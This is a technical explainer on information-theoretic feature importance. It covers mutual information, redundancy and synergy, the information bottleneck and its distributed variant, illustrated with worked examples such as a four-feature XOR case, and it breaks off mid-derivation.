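# Information decomposition and the information bottleneck as accounts of which input features matter

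## What it means for an input to be informative

The information bottleneck and partial information decomposition are two families of methods that use information theory to measure which parts of an input matter for an output. The input consists of *features*, written X1, X2 and so on, such as the columns of a table, the pixels of an image, the words of a text or the readings of an instrument. The output is the *target*, written Y, which can be an outcome in the world, such as a diagnosis, or the prediction of a trained model. Both families measure information in bits, using quantities that Claude Shannon defined in 1948 to study communication. An information bottleneck limits how many bits can pass from the input and shows which ones are worth keeping to predict the target. A partial information decomposition keeps the whole input and divides its information about the target according to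 whether several features each carry it, only one feature does, or only a combination of features does.

### Three questions about relevance

Importance scores that look interchangeable can differ because they measure different things. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using 731 days of bicycle rentals, with 12 features for each day. A random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, predicts the number of rentals well. One common score is the increase in the forest's error when a feature's values are shuffled; another is the increase when the forest is retrained without the feature. Both scores put temperature, season, humidity and days since the records began among the six most important features, but rank them differently.

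An analyst may want to know which features carry information about the outcome, Y. A feature does if knowing it alone allows better predictions of Y than knowing nothing. The analyst may separately want to know which features the best prediction needs. A feature is needed only if leaving it out makes the prediction worse even when all the others are available. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, a doctor with a panel of biomarkers might ask which markers are associated with a disease, or whether the laboratory can stop measuring one of them. A marker can meet one criterion without meeting the other. In *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) drew the same distinction between relevant and useful variables, and warned that the most relevant ones usually make a suboptimal set for prediction, particularly when they are redundant.

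The remaining question is which features a particular trained model uses. A model uses a feature if changing that feature, while the rest stay fixed, can change the output. This depends on the function the model computes, so two models that predict equally well can use different features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that whether an explanation should be faithful to the model or to the data depends on the application.

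In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) make such differences exact by defining each kind of importance by what it would take for a feature not to matter at all. They also separate out the causal question of whether intervening on a feature would change the outcome. If X drives M and M drives Y, then X has a causal effect on Y, although it adds nothing to a prediction that already includes M.

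### Measuring information in bits

The starting point is *entropy*, the average uncertainty about a variable:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

The entropy of X is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find out the value of X. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. *Conditional entropy*, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after one learns X.

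*Mutual information* is the difference between the two:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Suppose a witness reports the toss of a fair coin and is right nine times in ten. The report reduces the uncertainty about the toss from 1 bit to 0.47, so it carries 0.53 bits of information about the toss. This quantity, called mutual information, is symmetric, so the toss carries just as much information about the report. It is zero only when the two variables are independent, so it can detect dependence that correlation misses. For example, if X follows a bell curve centered on zero and Y is its square, their correlation is zero, as Raskutti and colleagues note, but their mutual information is not.

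*Conditional mutual information* is the same reduction for someone who already knows a third variable:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z)

Toss two fair coins, A and B, and let M record whether they match. A by itself carries nothing about M, but for someone who has seen B it settles M completely, so I(A;M|B) is 1 bit. The *chain rule* adds such terms up. For the two coins it reads

I(A,B;M) = I(A;M) + I(B;M|A) = 0 + 1 = 1 bit

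and it extends to any number of variables, taken one after another in any order.

Another route to mutual information goes through the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution p is from another, q:

D[p‖q] = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x))

*Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Shwartz-Ziv, 2022) explains the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q as the average number of extra bits needed to describe outcomes of p with a code designed for q. It is not a true distance, because the order matters. The divergence is 0.53 bits from the nine-in-ten coin to the fair coin, but 0.74 bits from the fair coin to the nine-in-ten coin. The first figure matches the witness's 0.53 bits because each report raises the probability of the reported side from one half to nine in ten, and mutual information is the average divergence from what one believes about Y after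 learning X to what one believed before. Bottleneck methods rely on this form because a program can often bound a divergence when it cannot compute the mutual information.

Two general facts about mutual information matter for everything built on it. The *data processing inequality* concerns any variable U that someone computes from X alone, with or without added randomness. It states that I(U;Y) ≤ I(X;Y), so no processing of the input can add information about the target. If a second witness hears only the first one's report and repeats it correctly nine times in ten, the second report matches the coin 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits, down from 0.53. The proof in *On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017) needs only the chain rule, which splits the joint information in two ways:

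I(X,U;Y) = I(X;Y) + I(U;Y|X) = I(U;Y) + I(X;Y|U)

Since U comes from X alone, it gives no further information about Y once X is known, so I(U;Y|X) is zero. It follows from the chain rule that I(X;Y) = I(U;Y) + I(X;Y|U). The last term cannot be negative, so I(X;Y) is at least as large as I(U;Y).

Mutual information also does not change when one relabels the values of X or of Y one to one, such as by converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit or coding diagnoses as numbers instead of words. This makes bits comparable across very different kinds of data. However, bits do not measure how much the information matters, so one bit about whether a patient survives counts the same as one bit about which ward the patient was in.

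All of these quantities depend on probabilities that in practice have to be estimated. Guyon and Elisseeff count 12 joint frequencies for a feature with four values and a target with three classes. Conditioning on all the other features requires far more estimates, since twenty two-valued features have more than a million combinations. *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994) describes how limited data can mislead a search for the smallest sufficient set of features. A social security number identifies each patient, so it determines the diagnosis within a given set of records. The search therefore returns that number alone, even though it doesn't help predict the diagnosis of new patients.

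### The four-feature example

An example with known probabilities avoids these difficulties. Let X1, X3 and X4 be independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, and let X2 be a copy of X1. The target, an outcome in the world, is the pair Y = (X1, X3 XOR X4), where XOR is 0 if the two coins agree and 1 if they differ. The three independent coins have eight equally likely combinations of values.

| X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 | Y |
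|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | (0, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) |

Each of the four values of Y occurs in two of the eight cases, so H(Y) is 2 bits. Together, the features determine Y and so carry all 2 bits.

On its own, X1 carries 1 bit of information about Y, because learning that X1 is 0 rules out two of Y's four values and reduces the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1. X2 is a copy of X1, so it also carries 1 bit. Learning that X3 is 0 leaves four cases, in which each value of Y appears once, so the uncertainty is still 2 bits. X3 therefore carries no information about Y on its own, and neither does X4.

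Now suppose all the features but one are already known. X1 and X2 each add nothing, because they have the same value. But someone who knows X1, X2 and X4 knows only the first half of Y and has a 50% chance of guessing the second. Learning X3 tells them the second half, so X3 adds 1 bit, and by symmetry so does X4.

| Feature | Alone: I(X_i;Y) | Given all the others: I(X_i;Y \| the rest) |
|---|---|---|
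| X1 | 1 | 0 |
| X2 | 1 | 0 |
| X3 | 0 | 1 |
| X4 | 0 | 1 |

The two obvious scores disagree on every feature. The single score counts the duplicated bit twice and misses the joint bit, while the conditional score does the reverse. Neither error shows in the totals, because both columns add up to 2 bits, the information the four features carry together.

Neither column is a safe guide to choosing features, either. Keeping only the features with a positive single score leaves X1 and X2, which together carry 1 bit. Keeping only those with a positive conditional score leaves X3 and X4, which also carry 1 bit together. Each choice discards half of the available information. The smallest sets that lose nothing are {X1, X3, X4} and {X2, X3, X4}, and the data provide no basis for choosing between them.

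The chain rule does not solve this problem either. Adding the features in the order X1, X2, X3, X4 gives contributions of 1, 0, 0 and 1 bits. In the reverse order, X4 contributes 0, X3 contributes 1, X2 contributes 1 and X1 contributes 0. Both orders give the correct total of 2 bits, but the credit goes to whichever copy is added first and whichever half of the XOR pair is added last.

Puzzles of this kind are old in machine learning. John and colleagues posed one called Correlated XOR, with five two-valued features, in which X4 is the opposite of X2, X5 is the opposite of X3, and the target is X1 XOR X2. A predictor needs X1 and either X2 or X4, and can ignore X3 and X5. They examined four definitions of relevance. Every feature is relevant under one, none is relevant under another, and only X1 is relevant under the other two. They proposed two degrees of relevance instead. A feature is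 *strongly relevant* if dropping it loses information even when all the others remain, and *weakly relevant* if it is not strongly relevant but adds information to some smaller set. In the four-feature example, X3 and X4 are strongly relevant, while X1 and X2 are weakly relevant. These labels describe the features better than either column does, but they do not show that X1 and X2 carry the same bit, or that X3 and X4 are informative only together.

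The scores also depend on how the input is divided into features. If we replace X3 with a new feature equal to X3 XOR X4, no information is lost, because X3 can be recovered from the new feature and X4. The total remains 2 bits, but the new feature carries 1 bit by itself, and X4 is now useless both alone and in combination with other features. Mixing features can change all the scores, although relabelling the values within one feature never changes any.

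Neither column shows which inputs a trained model uses. A model may get the first half of Y from X1, X2 or both, and its predictions will be correct in all eight cases.

### Redundancy and synergy

In the example, X1 and X2 are *redundant* because each gives the same information about the target. X3 and X4 are *synergistic*, which means they give information about the target only together.

An exact copy of a feature adds no information, but real features are seldom exact copies. If two witnesses watch the same coin toss and each is independently right nine times in ten, each report carries 0.53 bits about the result, and together they carry 0.74. The second report partly overlaps with the first but still adds 0.21 bits. Guyon and Elisseeff make this point with measurements that look redundant but separate two classes better when averaged, because averaging reduces the noise.

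Synergy also occurs outside logic puzzles. Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral (2021), in *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection*, give the example of a signal corrupted by noise. A separate measurement of the noise carries no information about the target on its own, so ranking features by their individual scores would discard it. But it is valuable together with the corrupted signal, because it can be used to correct for the noise.

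Wollstadt and colleagues point out that redundancy and synergy can occur at once and cancel, so one cannot always detect them by checking whether a feature's information falls or rises when one conditions on another feature. The four-feature example shows this if one groups its features into two inputs, A = (X1, X3) and B = (X2, X4). On its own, A carries 1 bit about Y, and it also carries 1 bit given B. The same holds for B given A, and the total is 2 bits. Two independent coins whose target is the pair of them give the same numbers. Yet the coins have no redundancy or synergy, while A and B share one bit about Y and provide the other only jointly. Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, use the grouped version, which they call RdnXor, against a popular measure of synergy that subtracts the inputs' separate information from their joint information. The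 measure returns zero for RdnXor, although one of its two bits is synergistic.

The information bottleneck builds a compressed version of the input and penalizes every bit kept from it. In the four-feature example, keeping both X1 and its copy X2 uses 1 bit, the same as keeping X1 alone, whereas keeping X3 without X4 uses 1 bit and provides no information about the target. Partial information decomposition instead divides the information into kinds. Here it should find one redundant bit, which X1 and X2 share, and one synergistic bit, which X3 and X4 provide only together.

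## The information bottleneck

Lossy compression needs a rule for what to discard. In rate distortion theory, the branch of information theory that covers lossy compression, the user must supply this rule as a function that scores how bad it is to replace one signal with another. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) argues that for most signals nobody knows the right function. For example, a transcript of speech keeps every word in far fewer bits than the sound wave, but no one can list in advance which components of the sound the words depend on. The paper instead uses a second variable, the target, to determine what is relevant. In a speech recording, the words are relevant if the target is the transcript, whereas the sound of the voice is relevant if the target is the speaker's identity.

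The method looks for a representation U that comes from the input X alone, possibly with added randomness. An *encoder*, p(u|x), gives the probability of each code u for each input x. The best encoder is the one that minimizes

β I(U;X) − I(U;Y)

Here I(U;X) is the number of bits taken from the input, I(U;Y) is the number of bits those provide about the target, and β is the minimum each further bit from the input must add to I(U;Y) to be worth keeping. At β = 0.1, it must add at least 0.1 bits. Tishby and colleagues multiply I(U;Y) by β instead, so their β is the inverse of this one. By the data processing inequality, U cannot carry more information about Y than about X, so once β reaches 1, no representation does better than a constant, which keeps no information about the input.

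### Sufficient statistics and the best encoder

Armano (2025), in *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons*, traces the information bottleneck to Ronald Fisher's 1922 work on sufficient statistics, which are summaries that lose no information about the quantity of interest. For example, the number of heads in ten tosses is sufficient for estimating a coin's bias, because the order of the tosses is irrelevant. Formally, a summary S of the data X is sufficient for a target Y if I(S;Y) = I(X;Y). The full record of tosses is also sufficient, but the number of heads is *minimal*, meaning that it can be computed from any other sufficient summary. For most distributions, no sufficient summary is much simpler than the data. The bottleneck therefore allows the summary to be random and to lose some information about the target, as Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) explain in *Opening the black box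 of Deep Neural Networks via Information*.

Suppose a blood test has four equally likely results, a, b, c and d, and patients with these results have a disease with probability 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. Recording the exact result takes 2 bits and gives 0.405 bits of information about the disease. Recording only whether the result was one of a and b or one of c and d takes 1 bit and gives 0.390 bits. The shorter record is half the length but keeps 96% of the information about the disease, and the exact result is the better choice of the two only if β is below 0.014.

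Tishby and colleagues proved that the best encoder must satisfy three equations at once:

p(u|x) = p(u) 2^(−D[p(y|x)‖p(y|u)]/β) / Z(x)

p(u) = Σ p(x) p(u|x), summed over x

p(y|u) = Σ p(y|x) p(x|u), summed over x

Z(x) only makes the probabilities for each input add up to 1. In the top equation, an input tends to receive the code whose prediction of the target is closest, in KL divergence, to the input's own. The use of KL divergence as the measure of distortion follows from the objective and is not a separate choice.

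The equations are circular, since the encoder depends on the codes' predictions and the predictions depend on the encoder. They can be solved by guessing an encoder and then updating each distribution in turn. In the blood test, the initial guess assigns a and b to code 1 and c and d to code 2, so the codes predict the disease with probability 0.85 and 0.15. Result a is 0.016 bits away from code 1 and 2.018 bits away from code 2. Dividing the difference of 2.002 bits by β = 0.25 gives about 8, and raising 2 to that power gives odds of 257 to 1 for code 1. For b, a less clear-cut result, the odds are 64 to 1. Because the assignments are no longer certain, code 1's prediction falls from 0.85 to 0.844, and it settles at 0.843 after a few more rounds. If β is above 0.5, both predictions converge to one half and the code is useless.

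Each round lowers the same quantity or leaves it unchanged, and that quantity is bounded below, so the procedure converges, though not necessarily to the best solution. *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation* (2023) points out that the equations also have suboptimal solutions. For example, an encoder that ignores its input satisfies them at every β.

### The information plane

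The *information plane* plots each representation U as a point, with I(U;X) on the horizontal axis and I(U;Y) on the vertical. The best representations form a curve, and no encoder can produce a point above it. The curve starts at zero, where U keeps nothing, and levels off at I(X;Y), the most any summary can provide about Y. For the blood test, the two-way summary lies at (1, 0.390) and the exact result at (2, 0.405).

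The slope of the curve is the number of bits about the target that the next bit of input provides. At the optimum for a given β this slope equals β, so raising β moves the solution down the curve to a steeper point. The blood-test curve has a slope of 0.5 at the origin, so when β is above 0.5 the optimal code keeps no information about the input. As β falls, codes split in two at certain critical values, first separating a and b from c and d, and then, at a much lower β, a from b. Tishby and colleagues described these splits as phase transitions that produce a hierarchy of increasingly fine distinctions. This ordering is a large part of the method's appeal for interpretation, because the distinctions that remain at the highest β are the most informative per bit.

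### A version that neural networks can learn

The iteration needs a complete table of probabilities, which nobody has for images or long records. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaced both information terms with bounds that a program can estimate from samples.

They began with a noisy encoder. A neural network reads the input x and produces a mean μ(x) and a spread σ(x) for each component of the code. The code is then

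u = μ(x) + σ(x) ε

where ε is fresh random noise from a standard bell curve. The noise limits the information: if two inputs have means that are close together compared with the spread, their codes are hard to tell apart. Since ε does not depend on the network's weights, ordinary gradient descent can adjust both the means and the spreads.

Next comes the cost. I(U;X) is the average, over inputs, of the divergence D[p(u|x)‖p(u)], where p(u) is the distribution of codes over all inputs together. That distribution is hard to compute, so Alemi and colleagues put a fixed one, r(u), in its place, usually a standard bell curve. The substitution adds a term that cannot be negative:

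average D[p(u|x)‖r(u)] = I(U;X) + D[p(u)‖r(u)] ≥ I(U;X)

The penalty is therefore an upper bound on the information taken from the input. For each component of the code, with mean μ and spread σ, it is (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)/2, divided by ln 2 to give bits. It is zero when every input gives a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, which makes the code pure noise. The bound can be loose. If two inputs are equally likely and the encoder gives them means of 1 and −1 and spreads of 0.1, the penalty is 3.3 bits, although identifying the input takes only 1 bit.

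The remaining term, I(U;Y), equals H(Y) − H(Y|U). A second network, the *decoder*, turns each code into predicted probabilities q(y|u) for the target. Its average loss, −log₂ q(y|u), is the uncertainty that really remains plus the divergence between the correct probabilities and the predicted ones:

average of −log₂ q(y|u) = H(Y|U) + average D[p(y|u)‖q(y|u)] ≥ H(Y|U)

Subtracting both sides from H(Y) gives a lower bound on the information about the target:

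I(U;Y) ≥ H(Y) + average log₂ q(y|u)

H(Y) is a constant that training cannot change, so one can leave it out. What the two networks minimize together is

β × average D[p(u|x)‖r(u)] − average log₂ q(y|u)

This is the usual classifier loss plus a penalty for each bit, and it is never below the original objective by more than the constant H(Y).

Alemi and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. An ordinary network misclassified 1.38% of the test digits, and a network with a bottleneck at β = 0.001 misclassified 1.13%. Above β = 0.01 the error rate rose sharply, because the code then carried less than the 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten digits. The best results came when the penalty was between 10 and 100 bits. Because the penalty is an upper bound on the information the code carries, it is unclear how much of the excess over 3.3 bits was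 information about the image and how much came from the bound being loose.

### Two bits from four features

In the four-feature example, where Y = (X1, X3 XOR X4) and X2 copies X1, each value of Y comes from a pair of inputs, such as 0000 and 0011. The ideal encoder gives both inputs in a pair the same code, so U is a relabeling of Y. U keeps 2 of the input's 3 bits and provides all 2 bits of information about Y. The dropped bit distinguishes the two inputs in each pair.

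This avoids both errors of the simple scores. The duplicate adds no bits to the code, and the encoder receives X3 and X4 together, so it captures their joint bit. But the method doesn't attribute the 2 bits to individual features. An encoder could take the first half of Y from X1 or from X2, and the code would be the same. If the target were the pair (X1, X3) instead, so that X4 was useless, the curve in the information plane would be identical. Measuring how much information U shares with each feature afterwards doesn't help either, because it gives 1, 1, 0 and 0 bits, the same as the single scores. Murphy and Bassett (2022) make the criticism more generally in *Interpretability with Full Complexity by Constraining Feature Information*. With one bottleneck for the entire input, U can be any function of the features, so it is unclear which features the relevant information came from.

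### When the input determines the target

Another, less obvious problem with the example is that its target is a deterministic function of its input, as in most classification tasks. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, showed that the curve is then no longer strictly concave.

For any representation U, I(U;Y) cannot exceed I(U;X) or H(Y). When X determines Y, a representation can reach both limits. Let U equal Y with probability α and otherwise be blank. All the information U carries about X is then also about Y, so I(U;X) and I(U;Y) both equal α H(Y). As α goes from 0 to 1, this representation traces a straight line from the origin to the corner at (H(Y), H(Y)). Beyond the corner the curve is flat, since there is nothing more to learn about Y.

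On the rising line, a representation with r bits scores −(1 − β)r. When β is between 0 and 1, the score improves as r increases, up to the corner. Above 1, the best r is zero, and at exactly 1 all points on the line tie. Sweeping β therefore finds only the two ends of the line. In the four-feature example, the solution jumps from 2 bits to none, so an analyst who hoped to see which bit survives as β increases never sees either bit alone. The blood test has no such jump, because each further bit about the result provides less information about the disease than the one before.

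To fix this, Kolchinsky and colleagues propose squaring the compression term and minimizing β I(U;X)² − I(U;Y). On the line where I(U;X) = I(U;Y) = r, the score becomes βr² − r, which is lowest at r = 1/(2β). In the four-feature example, β = 0.25 gives 2 bits, β = 0.5 gives 1 bit and β = 1 gives half a bit, so sweeping β now reaches every point on the line.

The information bottleneck objective does not determine which representation to use at a given point. With a limit of 1 bit, U could be X1, X3 XOR X4, or the whole of Y shown half the time and hidden otherwise. All three lie at (1, 1), so the objective scores them equally. This is the more serious problem for anyone who wants to rank features, and squaring the compression term does not solve it.

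Kolchinsky and colleagues saw both effects on MNIST, using a noisy layer of two units as the bottleneck. The ordinary objective produced only three kinds of solution: no compression, one cluster of codes for each digit, or a single cluster for everything. When the compression term was squared, they obtained 10, 6, 3 and 1 clusters as β rose. The groupings had no evident meaning. One solution with three clusters put the digit 1 in one, 7 in another and the other eight digits in the third. Other runs at the same β grouped the digits differently.

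The problem remains when the target is slightly noisy, because the solutions then cluster near the corner. It also directly affects attempts to explain a model, because the class an ordinary trained classifier picks is always a function of its input.

### Do networks learn by compressing?

In machine learning, the bottleneck is best known for the claim that networks lose information about their input during training. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks on 4,096 input patterns of 12 binary digits each and tracked every layer in the information plane. To compute the information, they divided each neuron's activity into 30 bins. The layers gained information about the target in a short early phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer one. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method,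 and believed that compression largely explains why deep networks do not overfit.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, disputed each part of this. They reproduced the compression with the original type of neuron, whose activity levels off at −1 and 1. As the weights grow, more activities fall into the two outermost bins, so the computed information drops. Hidden layers of ReLU neurons, which have no upper limit and are more common in practice, showed no compression phase. Compression also appeared when training involved no randomness. Some networks overfitted despite compressing, and others generalized well without it.

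The underlying problem is that in a network without noise, distinct inputs almost always produce distinct activities, however slight the difference. With 4,096 equally likely patterns, I(U;X) is therefore 12 bits both before and after training, and with continuous inputs it is typically infinite. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, concluded that the binned figure measures how tightly the activities cluster. When they added noise to the networks, which made the information finite, it did fall in some cases, as the activities for inputs of the same class moved closer together. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, reviewed twenty studies and found the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalization more convincing than the evidence for one. Findings on compression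 itself remain mixed. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites reports of it in some ReLU networks and in a large image classifier.

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, instead replaced I(U;X) as the measure of complexity. For each feature, they add the information it carries alone to the information that all the others carry together, then average these sums over the features. They compute this average for a version of the output weighted towards correct predictions. The new measure fell during training with all five types of neuron they tried, including ReLU, whereas the standard quantity fell with only one.

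Their measure of synergy is the total information minus that average. For two coins and their XOR, it is 1 bit, which is correct. In the four-feature example, the sums are 3, 3, 1 and 1 bits, so the average is 2 and the synergy is 2 − 2 = 0, because the redundant bit cancels the synergistic one. The new complexity term also depends only on inputs and outputs, so its fall does not show that hidden layers discard information. Two models that predict perfectly would score the same even if one used X1 and the other X2.

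This dispute concerns networks that are not explicitly trained to compress. But when an analyst uses a bottleneck as a measuring tool, the added noise makes the information finite, and the KL penalty limits it whether or not compression helps the network generalize. Saxe and colleagues left open whether the principle applies to networks with built-in noise, and Geiger considers the information plane unproblematic for such networks if the estimates are accurate.

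Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that were pure noise. The hidden layer's information about the input as a whole did not fall during training. Its information about the 30 relevant inputs grew, while its information about the 70 irrelevant ones rose at first and then fell. This compression was visible only when they measured the two groups separately.

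## A separate bottleneck for each input

The *distributed information bottleneck* measures every feature separately by giving each one its own encoder and its own penalty. Encoder i receives only the feature X_i and turns it into a code U_i. A second network receives all the codes, written U = (U1, U2, ...), and predicts the target from them. Training minimizes

β Σ I(U_i;X_i) − I(U;Y), summed over the features

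β is again the price of a bit, now charged on every feature separately. With a single bottleneck for the whole input, an encoder could compute X3 XOR X4 and pay only for the result. Separate encoders cannot do this, because neither of them receives both features. Features can combine only after the bottlenecks, so one can trace every bit the second network receives to the feature it came from.

### Reports from separate clinics

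The method comes from communication theory. Estella Aguerri and Zaidi (2017), in *Distributed Information Bottleneck Method for Discrete and Gaussian Sources*, imagine several clinics that each run a different test on a patient. The clinics do not confer, and each sends a short report to a third party, who diagnoses the patient from the reports alone. The problem is to find how short the reports can be for a given amount of information about the disease. Information theorists call this the CEO problem, after a chief executive who relies on brief reports from separate agents. *Distributed Variational Representation Learning* (Estella Aguerri and Zaidi, 2018) adds a version that neural networks can learn.

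Their theory assumes that the features are independent once the target is known, as when each clinic's errors are unrelated to the others'. Synergy can break this assumption. In the four-feature example, where Y = (X1, X3 XOR X4) and X2 copies X1, anyone who knows Y can work out X4 from X3. Estella Aguerri and Zaidi note that their algorithms still run in such cases, but the results can no longer be interpreted in the same way as relevance and complexity.

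Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *The Distributed Information Bottleneck reveals the explanatory structure of complex systems*, turned the method into a tool for interpretation. A single encoder could read every column of a table, but they deliberately kept the encoders separate. The lengths of the reports, which the original problem aimed to keep short, became the result of interest. They also used a simpler loss than the original, which changes how the method treats copies.

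### One training run, many models

In practice, each feature gets the same KL penalty that Alemi and colleagues used for a whole input, so the networks minimize

β Σ average D[p(u_i|x_i)‖r(u_i)] − average log₂ q(y|u)

For a numerical target, Murphy and Bassett replace the last term with the squared error of the prediction. This means β is no longer a ratio of bits to bits, and researchers have to find its useful range again for each dataset.

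In their experiments on tabular data, each numerical value first becomes a set of sine waves of different frequencies, because small networks have difficulty learning sharp distinctions between values of a single number. An encoder with two layers of 128 units turns these into a noisy code with eight components. The second network, with two layers of 256 units, takes all the codes as input and can combine them in any way.

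Training starts with β at 0.00002, so the networks first learn the relationship with almost no penalty on using information. β then rises steadily on a logarithmic scale to 2, and the networks discard the bits that contribute least to prediction, until the codes are pure noise. Each stage of the run is a model with its own error and its own number of bits from each feature, so a single run of 50,000 or 100,000 steps yields a range of models. On one graphics card, a run took a couple of minutes for a table with 12 features and about two hours for one with 136.

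The direction of the sweep matters for synergy. If the codes for X3 and X4 are both noise, opening one slightly does not improve the prediction, so the gradient does not push either one open. Starting with open bottlenecks avoids this problem. But Murphy and Bassett acknowledge that training with the KL penalty does not guarantee optimal codes. A single sweep also leaves each model little time to adjust before β changes again.

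### Bits per feature, and what they distinguish

The *allocation*, the number of bits each feature provides at a given β, is the simplest result to read. Murphy and Bassett plot it in a distributed version of the information plane, whose horizontal axis is the total number of bits taken from all the features. In an artificial example with 10,000 samples, two interventions affect a yes-or-no outcome, one more strongly than the other. As the total increases, the plot shows information from the stronger intervention first and from the weaker one later.

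As with a single bottleneck, the KL penalty can exceed the number of bits a code carries. Murphy and Bassett (2024), in *Information decomposition in complex systems via machine learning*, call it a rather poor estimate of the information. They still train with it, but afterwards calculate upper and lower bounds on each I(U_i;X_i) that are about 0.01 bits apart. The earlier results on tabular data use the penalty itself, so "4 bits" there means at most 4 bits.

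A number of bits does not show which distinctions the code preserves. For this, Murphy and Bassett compare the codes of every pair of values of a feature using the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures the overlap between two distributions:

BC(x, x′) = Σ √(p(u|x) p(u|x′)), summed over u

The coefficient is 1 if the two values produce identical distributions of codes, in which case nothing after the bottleneck can depend on which value occurred. It is 0 if the two values never produce the same code. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation, it is 0.88 when the means are one standard deviation apart and 0.14 when they are four apart. Arranged in a grid, the coefficients form a *distinguishability matrix*, which shows the values of the feature that remain distinguishable to the model.

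Suppose a feature records the season, with four equally likely values. Identifying the season takes 2 bits. One way to keep only 1 bit is a hard grouping, with one code for winter and autumn and another for spring and summer:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Spring | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Autumn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Another way is a soft grouping with four codes. Winter produces code 1 or 2 with equal probability, spring 2 or 3, summer 3 or 4, and autumn 4 or 1. Each code still leaves two seasons possible, so this also conveys exactly 1 bit, but the matrix is different:

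| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Spring | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| Autumn | ½ | 0 | ½ | 1 |

The model can never separate winter from autumn under the hard grouping, but under the soft one it can separate them half the time, and no two seasons merge completely. Only the hard grouping fits the common picture of one bit as the answer to a yes-or-no question.

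Murphy, Zhang and Bassett (2024) point out in *Surveying the space of descriptions of a composite system with machine learning* that a feature with four values has 15 possible hard groupings. If the values are equally likely, only three of these groupings carry exactly 1 bit, but infinitely many soft compressions do. Because soft codes are hard to read, Murphy and colleagues add a second stage of training that pushes every coefficient to 0 or 1. This makes the codes easier to describe but changes the information they carry.

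### Copies and XOR in the four-feature example

One can find the exact minimum of the loss by hand for the four-feature example. X1 and X2 are independent of X3 and X4, so the loss splits into one part for the copies and another for the XOR pair.

For the copies, the part to minimize is

β [I(U1;X1) + I(U2;X2)] − I(U1,U2;X1)

If one code passes its whole bit and the other is noise, the loss is β − 1. If both pass their bit, the loss is 2β − 1, because the second bit adds β to the loss and provides no new information. Splitting the bit between the codes is no better than using one. Suppose each code shows its coin half the time and is otherwise blank. Together they still pass 1 bit, but both show the coin a quarter of the time and neither does a quarter of the time. They therefore provide only 0.75 bits of information, and the loss is β − 0.75.

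This holds however the bit is shared between the two copies. The two codes together provide I(U1;X1) + I(U2;X2) − I(U1;U2) bits, and the overlap I(U1;U2) is zero only if one of the codes is noise. The best solution therefore takes the whole bit from one copy and nothing from the other when β is below 1, and nothing from either when β is above 1. If the bit comes from X1, the information taken from X2 stays at zero, although X2 is equally informative. The reverse solution has the same loss, so chance during training determines which copy is used.

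Murphy and colleagues give an identity that explains the penalty on copies:

Σ I(U_i;X_i) = I(U;X) + TC(U)

Here TC is the *total correlation*, the sum of the codes' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. The summed penalty is the ordinary penalty plus a term for information the codes repeat. If both copies pass their bit, I(U;X) and TC(U) are each 1 bit, so the summed penalty counts 2 bits.

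The original loss does not charge twice. With s as the price, Estella Aguerri and Zaidi minimize

H(Y|U) + s Σ [I(U_i;X_i) + H(Y|U_i)]

The extra term, H(Y|U_i), is the uncertainty about the target that remains after seeing one code alone. If U1 takes a bit from X1, I(U1;X1) rises by 1 but H(Y|U1) falls by 1, so the bit adds no penalty. The same is true of X2, so both codes can carry the bit. This makes sense for communication, because clinics with related results can shorten their reports without conferring if the receiver knows how the results are related. For two copies of a coin whose target is the coin itself, the original formula gives a total length of 1 bit even if both codes are complete. The zero for X2 therefore results from the simpler loss as much as from the data.

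For the XOR pair, suppose the predictor received X4 itself instead of the code U4. This could not reduce its information. Once X4 is known, learning about X3 XOR X4 is the same as learning about X3, and only U3 carries information about X3. It follows that

I(U3,U4; X3 XOR X4) ≤ I(U3;X3)

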